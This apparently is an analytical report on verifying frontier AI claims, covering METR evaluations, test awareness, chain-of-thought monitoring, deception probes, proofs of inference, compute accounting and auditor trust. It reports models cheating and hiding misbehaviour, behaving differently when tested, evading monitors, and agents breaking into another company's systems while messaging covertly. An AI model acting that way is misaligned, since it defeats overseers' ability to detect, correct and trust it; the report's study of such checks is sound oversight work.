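METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on trusting OpenAI's scores and on assuming that the model did not depart from the trend.

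METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. The tasks in its original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, as its progress report for February noted (METR, 2026), and by May METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that evaluators need some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the limit of the available tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the figures for recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those for older models changed less.

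METR has since built harder tests, and on 20 November it published results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, but the models did much worse where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff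 considered none of the tests useful.

Critics think such measurements overstate what AI can do in practice. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were contrived and that computers could score them, which leaves out much of what makes real work hard. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show it handling far shorter tasks than the charts imply. These criticisms are compatible with the elicitation gap, because a model can be less useful in a messy office than its score suggests and still have a dangerous ability that no tester has drawn out. Neither possibility helps the hospital much in judging summaries, which METR does not test.

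### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's later behaviour well only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. But models can often tell tests from real use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 at telling transcripts of the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when an AI company's employees seemed to be asking. A hospital doctor might therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the developer's own staff saw.

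Testers have the most difficulty when they try to show that something is absent, such as a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that conceals a goal whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model with no such goal. By Bayes' rule, a clean report would then leave suspicion of a hidden goal unchanged, because both models would be equally likely to produce one. More tests of the same kind would not help. Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing is often enough for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within certain limits.

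Sol's bad behaviour partly reassured METR, because the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly and OpenAI caught and reported it. This suggests that OpenAI would also have caught worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learnt to avoid detection. Evaluators can hardly tell from pre-release testing whether a model has improved or has become better at hiding its misbehaviour, and METR thinks they need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

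For a time, developers and evaluators had another source of evidence in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People or other programs can read it for signs of bad intentions, but it was never a complete record. Research cited in *The Open-Box Fallacy* found that models often used hints from testers without mentioning them in their reasoning. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

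OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. It also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

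Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, with no written reasoning, Astra can probably complete tasks that take a human 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra nearly exhausted that set of tests too. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its reported design. They feared other companies would take that design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

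### Looking inside the model

If a model's answers and written reasoning can both mislead, the obvious next step is to examine the model itself. Interpretability is the study of the internal activity that produces a model's behaviour, and it has had some successes. Seth and Sankarapu describe a simple statistical detector, called a linear probe, that researchers trained to pick out deceptive answers from a model's internal activity. It caught 95 to 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest answers. In another experiment, teams tried to find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team that had neither the tools nor access to the model's data, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed.

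A probe that catches at least 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones can still be hard to use. If 100 of a model's million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The probe was also tested on kinds of deception that researchers had set up, and nobody knows how well it would detect a kind they had not imagined. A clean reading from the probe is better evidence than a clean test result, but it does not prove that a model has no hidden goals.

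Researchers are also far from fully explaining what happens inside a large model. A single unit in the network can help represent many different ideas, so its activity has no simple meaning. One popular method for separating these ideas has done worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that inspecting a model's internals is necessary for the most serious claims but not yet mature enough to settle them. They want evaluators to have access to those internals to run probes and compare a model before and after training.

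*The Open-Box Fallacy* goes further and argues that understanding a model's internals should not decide whether anyone may use it. Its main evidence is a study in a clinical setting, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. The model in some sense registered the hazard but did not act on it, so an inspector who looked only at the internals would have been too optimistic. The paper also notes that society controls surgeons through examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence, not by studying their minds. It proposes authorising each use of a model separately, on similar conditions, and withholding approval if any condition is missing.

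This is good advice for the hospital, because it can check summaries against records, name someone who is responsible for errors, and stop using the model if the error rate rises. But the hospital has to actually do the monitoring. The paper cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 62 had documents describing a forward-looking study of performance after release.

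The comparison with surgeons is weaker when the danger is a model that deceives its overseers. The reasons to trust a surgeon, such as her fear of losing her licence, apply poorly to an AI system, and withdrawing approval after a disaster may be too late. The authors accept that inspecting a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect a deceptive goal, and that it is necessary where nothing else gives a reliable signal. So they disagree with Seth and Sankarapu less than their paper's title suggests, at least about the cases that matter most to governments.

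### Why nobody can simply prove that a model is safe

A mathematical proof would cover every case, including the rare ones that tests miss. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, as a reason why such proofs can never work for AI. The theorem concerns any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing a particular word. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

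The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, which engineers regularly produce. It also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory and accept inputs of any length. A fixed model with a limit on its input length can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all, though with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and inputs of 1,000 fragments, there would be about 10^4,699 of them. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the theorem's assumptions. Even then, developers could choose to build only systems that they know how to prove safe.

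Size is the practical obstacle to proving that an AI system is safe. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions. But Levy and Perl explain that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take impossibly long as networks grow, and exact proofs are out of reach beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. Frontier models are vastly larger. Levy and Perl propose that regulators set an acceptable failure rate and use statistics to check whether a system meets it. On networks small enough for exact calculation, their method came within one percentage point of the true answer. However, it considers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, and it relies on a statistical assumption that does not always hold for language models.

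A valid proof establishes only that a system meets its written specification, and some requirements are hard to specify. A collision between two aircraft is easy to define mathematically, but "this summary will not harm the patient" is not, because harm depends on what the doctor already knows, how busy she is and how the patient's body responds. Levy and Perl note that nobody has recorded a commercial airline crash caused by a failure of software certified under the main aviation standard. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this. The plane's flight-control software did broadly what its specification required, but that specification allowed a single faulty sensor to make the software push the nose down.

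In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed an answer to some of these difficulties. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. The guarantee could be a bound on the probability of harm, and it need not cover the whole AI system. For example, a large model that nobody understands could propose a plan, and a small, well-understood program could reject any plan without a valid proof.

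Critics have mostly attacked the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody has models of biology or human behaviour accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. His objection seems right for open-ended uses such as general medical advice, but less damaging for narrow ones. Engineers could prove that a drug pump never exceeds the prescribed dose, for example, but the proof would not show whether the doctor had prescribed the right dose.

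The British government's research agency ARIA has funded a programme led by Dalrymple to develop these methods, but no frontier model comes with such a guarantee. Later proposals often offer only partial guarantees. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a hypothetical care robot with three layers of protection, one of which checks its movements against a mathematical model of how it moves. If the layers had illustrative chances of 95, 90 and 92 percent of holding, and no one knew how often they failed together, designers could guarantee only that all three would hold at least 77 percent of the time. Real layers might do better, but designers would need evidence about how often they fail together to show it.

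### How soon findings expire

Findings about an AI system also go out of date. The hospital's 300 clean summaries are evidence about the version that wrote them. If the developer updates the model, the 3/n bound no longer applies, and strictly the hospital has to start testing again from zero. A small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, so the old results are still somewhat informative, but the hospital cannot tell from outside whether an update was small.

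A test finding can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Someone may discover a better way to draw out an ability, or connect the model to new tools. A hospital using the model may start sending it longer records or records of patients from another clinic. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is especially likely to become outdated, since one successful attempt to draw out that ability disproves it.

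Evaluators also work more slowly than developers release models. METR says measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, takes at least one to two weeks. Its public list, last updated in May 2026, had no figures for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the time horizon of leading models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60 percent during an eleven-week assessment and tenfold in a year. A government relying on a year-old finding would then greatly underestimate what the best models can do.

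The hospital can reduce this problem at modest cost by keeping a fixed set of records, including many rare and difficult cases, and rerunning the model on them after every update and at regular intervals. It should keep the set private so that the developer cannot train on it, and add new cases as its patients change. It also needs the developer to announce updates, and a way to detect unannounced ones.

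## Checking what a developer trained and deployed

The hospital can rerun its test on its private set of records whenever it likes, but a steady score does not establish which model wrote the summaries, because two versions can agree on 300 records and differ on the next one. No test of the model shows what else the developer trained, what data it used, or how its own staff use its systems. Checking those things takes company records, special hardware or mathematics. The four claims that matter most are that the deployed model is the one auditors examined, that the company did no large training run in secret, that the training data and methods were as described, and that internal deployment followed the company's own rules.

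### Is the deployed model the audited one?

To identify the model it tested, the auditor first needs to compute a cryptographic hash of the weights. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and with a good function nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. If the developer then showed that the machines answering the hospital held weights with the same hash, the hospital would know that the audit applied to its model. But the hospital cannot look inside those machines, so it needs a way to learn the hash that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

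Hardware attestation uses the processor to show which software and model weights a server has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor. When a server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, and that software can hash the weights. The processor signs these hashes with its key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compare the hashes with the expected ones. Some chips also keep data encrypted in a protected area called a secure enclave, which the machine's owner cannot read.

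Attestation works only if the manufacturer has kept its keys safe, the chip's built-in software has no serious flaw, somebody has reviewed the code behind the expected hash, and the hospital's requests go to the machine that signed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that attestation is available now for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, but that the protection Nvidia declares for it excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That gap is more serious for an auditor than for a bank that rents a cloud server and mainly fears thieves and curious technicians, because the developer being audited may control the building where the chips are.

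Evaluators have begun to try enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, describes a small pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute wanted to keep its test questions secret, and a developer in Anthropic's position would want to keep its weights secret, so the team ran the model and a set of biology questions together inside H100 enclaves in the cloud. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot with a proprietary model. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, and then Singapore's AI safety institute put unreleased questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Neither could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.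 NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

These pilots show that two parties who distrust each other can run a test together, but they don't show that the tested model is the one being sold. Showing that would require the same fingerprint to appear in an attestation from the servers customers use.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and attaches to a reply a proof that the committed model produced it. To make the proof, a program encodes every intermediate number in the model's calculation as polynomials, so that a correct calculation makes certain polynomials equal. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the checker compares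 them at a point drawn at random from 2^64 possibilities, a false calculation has less than one chance in ten trillion of passing the comparison. Real systems combine many such comparisons and draw the random points by hashing the proof so far, which stops the developer from choosing points that would let a false proof pass.

For years these proofs required far too much computation. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best of them were still thousands of times slower than running the model. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with outside academics and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference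 prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. It also reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, that an ordinary computer processor checks it in about 17 seconds, and that making the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model with a standard tool. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, that takes about nine seconds.

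FlashProve's scope is narrower than these figures suggest. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than most patients' records, and works only with models of Maverick's type, which activate a small part of the network for each token. Its main benchmark proved a single token of each reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token took no measurably longer. The article also reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use the system in Claude and that the system's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply, so a patient summary that had lost its last paragraph, with the allergies in it, would still verify.

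The larger difficulty is that a proof needs exact whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals whose last digits can change with the order of the sums. FlashProve therefore proves results for a whole-number version of the model. According to Solberg, that version's most likely next token differed from the ordinary version's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If differences at the lower rate fell independently, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in a thousand times. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched in full. A developer that wanted to prove its replies would in practice have to serve the whole-number version, and the hospital would have to test that version before buying it.

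Competing systems make different compromises. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. It proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds. But each proof leaks some information, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from unmodified commercial services without revealing weights or hidden instructions. That would remove most of FlashProve's limits, but the claim is based on tests by one independent researcher and deserves caution until others have repeated them.

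A developer can prove a random sample of its replies instead of all of them. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 2 percent of replies, proofs for 149 replies would catch the substitution with 95 percent probability, by the sampling arithmetic given earlier, provided the hospital picked those replies at random after receiving them. At FlashProve's rates, the hospital would download 2.8 gigabytes and spend 42 minutes checking. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an auditing method and reports that it slows the service by less than 1 percent. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then opens random parts of it, which gives less certainty but takes much less computation. These checks would catch a company that often cheats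 to save money, but would probably miss one that altered the model for one customer on one day.

Auditors who hold the weights have an option that takes less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the server send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each reply. The auditor recomputes the record and can detect a change in the model, prompt or numerical precision. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a write-up of a meeting on AI verification, calls proof of which model version is running both feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to know if an insider has tampered with their models. Of the four claims, the one about which model is running is closest to having a practical check. But a match on the weights doesn't show whether the developer has changed the filters and tools around the model.

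### Was there an undisclosed training run?

Large training runs need thousands of chips for weeks or months, so they are hard to hide from someone who can count chips. In compute accounting, an auditor uses invoices, cloud contracts and site visits to establish how many chips the company owns or rents. She multiplies that number by the length of the period being audited and by the speed the chips achieve in practice to get the number of operations the company could have performed. She then subtracts the operations accounted for in the company's job logs and investigates the rest.

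Take a developer with 100,000 chips over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable figure for what it achieves in a real training run. The company's capacity for the quarter is then about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the logs leave 2 percent unexplained, that is 2,000 chips:

2,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

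The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Logs that explain 98 percent of capacity in a quarter could therefore leave nearly a third of that amount unexplained. Over a year at the same rate, the unexplained computation would exceed the total used to train GPT-4. The logs would have to explain 99.7 percent of capacity to keep the unexplained computation below 10^24 operations a quarter.

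Electricity bills would not help much. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the 2,000 chips draw about 3 of the site's 140 megawatts, and demand at a busy data centre can easily vary by more than 3 megawatts.

Unexplained chip time is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, because chips break, jobs crash and researchers forget to label experiments. How the missing hours are spread also matters. Two thousand neighbouring chips with no records for the same three months could have trained one model, but a few minutes missing here and there on every chip could hardly have done so. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with plutonium stuck in the pipes of a processing plant, but the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as the amount that matters. The closest equivalent for AI is probably the EU's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. That threshold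 is a poor guide to what a hidden run could do, because a developer can make an existing model more dangerous with further training that uses only a small fraction of the original computing.

A company hiding a training run would probably log the chips as doing something else, such as answering customers. The auditor can compare the logged answers with the number of tokens customers paid for, or rerun a sample of requests to see whether the answers match. Reruns need a service that always gives the same output for the same request, which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, achieved in 2025 while losing about 20 percent of its speed. Otherwise, small rounding differences leave room for hidden work on a server that seems to be serving customers. Statistical checks can limit this hidden work but not rule it out. FlashProve-style proofs could also help. Anthropic suggests using them to check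 rules on the pace of AI development, presumably because a chip that provably spent the day answering customers did not spend it training a successor.

The job logs need protection from later editing. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash of its own contents together with the hash of the entry before:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

If the auditor receives the log's latest hash every evening, the company cannot rewrite Tuesday's entry on Friday without changing every hash from Tuesday on, and the auditor would notice. But the hashes don't show whether the entry was true when the company wrote it. To check that, the auditor needs other evidence, such as network traffic or the recollections of the staff who ran the job.

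METR's work at Anthropic showed that an evaluator with good access can already learn about runs that customers don't know about. Ruling out a run the company wants to hide is harder, and Brundage and colleagues expect only an AAL-3 audit to catch most hidden runs.

Governments that wanted to limit each other's AI development would need stronger evidence still, because each would assume the other was trying to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check compliance. Researchers on such agreements count six largely independent approaches: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of these have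 not been built or seriously tested. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres, and invites engineers to point out errors in the draft. The research needed before a treaty could rely on any of these methods has not yet been done.

### Were the data and methods as described?

The hospital might care about the developer's statement that it does not train its models on customers' data, and governments might care whether training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. The evidence on both is in the code, the lists of data, the logs of the run and the copies of the model that engineers save during training. A team with access to all of this can read a sample and interview the people who wrote it, as in other audits.

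In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which the developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between them. A checker picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result is close to the next. The checker can't require an exact match because training on different machines gives slightly different results. Jia's team argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as the training itself. Other researchers soon disproved this, and in 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues showed that forgery took less computation and was more reliable than even the first critics had thought. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how training works.

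Even a secure version would often miss rare faults, like any other small sample. If a developer wanted to hide five of a training run's 1,000 stretches, a checker who repeated ten stretches at random would have about a 5 percent chance of picking one of the five. Training on a few thousand hospital records could take up much less of the run than five stretches, and so be even easier to miss.

The newer work relies on cryptography. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way for a provider to prove that a reply came from a model trained on approved data, without revealing the data or the weights. This could be useful to the hospital, though evidence that the model was trained on approved data doesn't show that it was trained on nothing else. A more ambitious design would attach a proof to every step of a training run, so that rules about the data or computing used could apply during the run. Its designer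 expects a usable prototype in about three years and custom chips for it in six to ten.

A proof of training must also cover every change up to the final model. Developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run, often with a different kind of data, so a perfect record of the first nine months doesn't cover changes made in the tenth. The final saved copy must also have the same fingerprint as the model the hospital uses, and checking this again requires attestation or a proof of inference. For now, anyone who relies on a developer's description of its training is relying mostly on the developer and on whoever has read its files.

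### Did internal deployment follow the rules?

A developer's rules might require that a monitoring program watch every AI agent that can reach the company's important systems. An auditor can check this by comparing the list of agent sessions in the computing records with the list of sessions in the monitoring system. Any session that appears only in the computing records is a possible breach. An auditor with access to both lists could do this now. The check works best when different teams keep the two lists, because a single careless team would probably leave the same sessions off both.

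During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had a program that read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but the program did not run on those tests. OpenAI says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Comparing the two lists would have revealed the gap.

But the records also contained warnings that staff saw and misread. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to one of the tests, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. In early July, staff dealt with a compromised server without realising that the agents had been using it to send each other messages. A tamper-evident log would have preserved these records but would not have prevented the misreadings. An outside evaluator might have interpreted the warnings differently or,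 knowing less about the system, might have made the same mistake.

Cryptography can do little to help check this claim, because the hard part is interpreting the rules. If a rule says that staff must review "high-risk" uses of agents, somebody has to decide which uses are high-risk. Embedded evaluators can watch people make these decisions, which provides the best evidence available, but only about the decisions they see.

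### What the checks themselves rest on

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the general problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is a program that turns code people can read into instructions a machine can run. Thompson showed how to make a compiler that inserted a secret back door into the login program and passed this ability on to every new copy of the compiler. Programmers could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong, because the fault was in the tool that built them. Inspecting that tool would require another tool, which would itself need inspecting.

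Every check in this section rests on something in the same way.

| Claim | Main checks | What the checks take on trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed model is the audited one | Attested fingerprints; cryptographic proofs | The chip maker and the security of the building; for proofs, the checking software and the auditor's fingerprint | Attestation on sale; proofs at prototype stage |
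| No undisclosed large training run | Compute accounting; tamper-evident logs | The count of chips is complete and the job labels are true | Partial checks possible; no whole-company check that would defeat concealment |
| Data and methods as described | Reading code and records; repeating parts of the training | The records run without a gap to the final model | Manual review possible; secure proofs years away |
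| Internal deployment followed the rules | Comparing activity with monitoring records; embedded evaluators | Agents leave records, and somebody understands them | Possible now with broad access |

FlashProve is a good example because its makers took the problem seriously. They wrote a slow checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and established that it accepts only the statements their security theorem covers. They also wrote a fast checker for everyday use, which agreed with the slow one on every test. Yet Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand. Ticong adds that Claude helped optimise the verification software. A person who distrusted both Anthropic and its models would want that reader to be independent of both.

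Verification seems useful despite this regress, because some things are safer to rely on than others. A mathematical result that thousands of specialists have examined, or a chip maker that gains nothing when a customer cheats, is a better basis for trust than the word of the company under suspicion. The hospital still has to trust somebody, but that may be somebody with fewer reasons to mislead it.

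Independent checks also help, as the computer scientist David Wheeler showed for Thompson's example. His method is to build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same code again, and compare the output with the suspect program. If the two match exactly, the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies. The second compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it is free of the same trick.

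Auditors can do something similar by combining checks that fail in different ways. Someone who forges a chip's signature has not thereby fooled the electricity meter or silenced an engineer. But the gain has a limit. Suppose each check has a 20 percent chance of missing a hidden training run for reasons of its own, and there is a 5 percent chance of a failure that defeats all of them together, such as a data centre that nobody knew to inspect. With k checks, the chance that all of them miss the run is

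0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k

One check misses 24 percent of the time, two together miss 8.8 percent, and three miss 5.8 percent. Ten more would barely help, because a 5 percent chance remains that all of them fail together. After the second or third check, an auditor would do better to look for what the checks have in common, such as a supplier, a list of data centres, or a company that pays for all of them.

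Checks that a copy matches the original also cannot reveal a fault that was already in the original. In 2024, a back door was discovered in xz, a widely used file-compression program. One of the project's maintainers, who had contributed useful work for more than two years, had put it in the official release. Anyone who rebuilt the program from those release files would have reproduced the back door exactly. Similarly, if an employee tampered with a model before the auditor took its fingerprint, and the auditor's tests missed the tampering, every later proof would correctly confirm that the hospital was using the fingerprinted model, even though that model had been tampered with.

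## Whether to believe the evaluators

Much of the evidence that would settle the hospital's doubts is confidential. An evaluator such as METR reads it and publishes a conclusion, and the hospital has to decide whether to believe the evaluator. The hospital then relies on the evaluator's word rather than only the developer's. This is an improvement only if the evaluator can understand the evidence, has no stake in the conclusion, and is free to publish bad news.

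An evaluator that withholds findings can mislead the hospital as badly as an incompetent one. Suppose the auditor still finds 70 percent of hidden violations and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent companies, but publishes only half of its adverse findings, because developers talk it out of the others or because it fears losing access. Among 1,000 developers, 100 of them hiding a violation, it would now clear 65 of the guilty instead of 30, and about 878 of the innocent. The chance that a developer with a clean report was hiding a violation would be 6.9 percent, twice what it would be if the auditor published everything. The clean report could read exactly the same in both cases, but if the hospital would lose 20 times as much from misplaced trust as it would gain from well-placed trust, it could rely on the developer only if the auditor published everything.

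### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows the difficulty well, because METR had unusually good access but could publish little of what it found most informative. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The material included test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of training, computing use, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them. METR interviewed about 15 key members of staff on a wide range of topics set in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. It also worked closely with two Anthropic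 researchers whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on measuring the acceleration. Their help was probably indispensable, but it also means that Anthropic's own experts shaped much of what METR saw. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent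 of the acceleration.

The estimate of the pace is better supported than the estimate of its cause. METR considered staff estimates of their own productivity very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering the polls and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But METR thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if Anthropic was about to automate more of its research. Scripps News reports that members of METR's team disagreed about some of this.

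Anthropic's cuts removed most of the best evidence from a report of about 100 pages. METR acknowledged that, as a result, the report was not transparent about its evidence and the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions and that he shared many of them. He added that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but was still weighing the pros and cons. His argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could make the same one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

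There are still some grounds for believing METR. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it reported a result that contradicted its own forecast. It also disclosed that its conclusions depended on evidence readers could not see, which a less scrupulous evaluator might not have done. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to publish. Readers can't check whether that is true or whether METR misread the data, and thezvi suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report.

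### The August estimate in public and in private

Anthropic had published its own account of the acceleration on 14 August, in a 186-page risk report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

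Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how much this public version understated the acceleration METR saw in the private one.

The August statement and METR's October estimate use different baselines, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with Anthropic's actual pace in earlier years. METR's criticism was about the acceleration already under way in August, so later progress cannot explain the gap, although Anthropic's published estimates did rise during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5.

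This does not show that Anthropic set out to deceive anyone. A company that removes its most commercially sensitive figures from a report will tend to remove the most striking ones, so what remains will look tamer than the original. When the August report came out, thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it a moderately positive sign about the company, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Ordinary readers could not check whether it was, but METR could partly check by reading both versions. Such comparisons may be the most useful thing an evaluator with confidential access can do for people without it.

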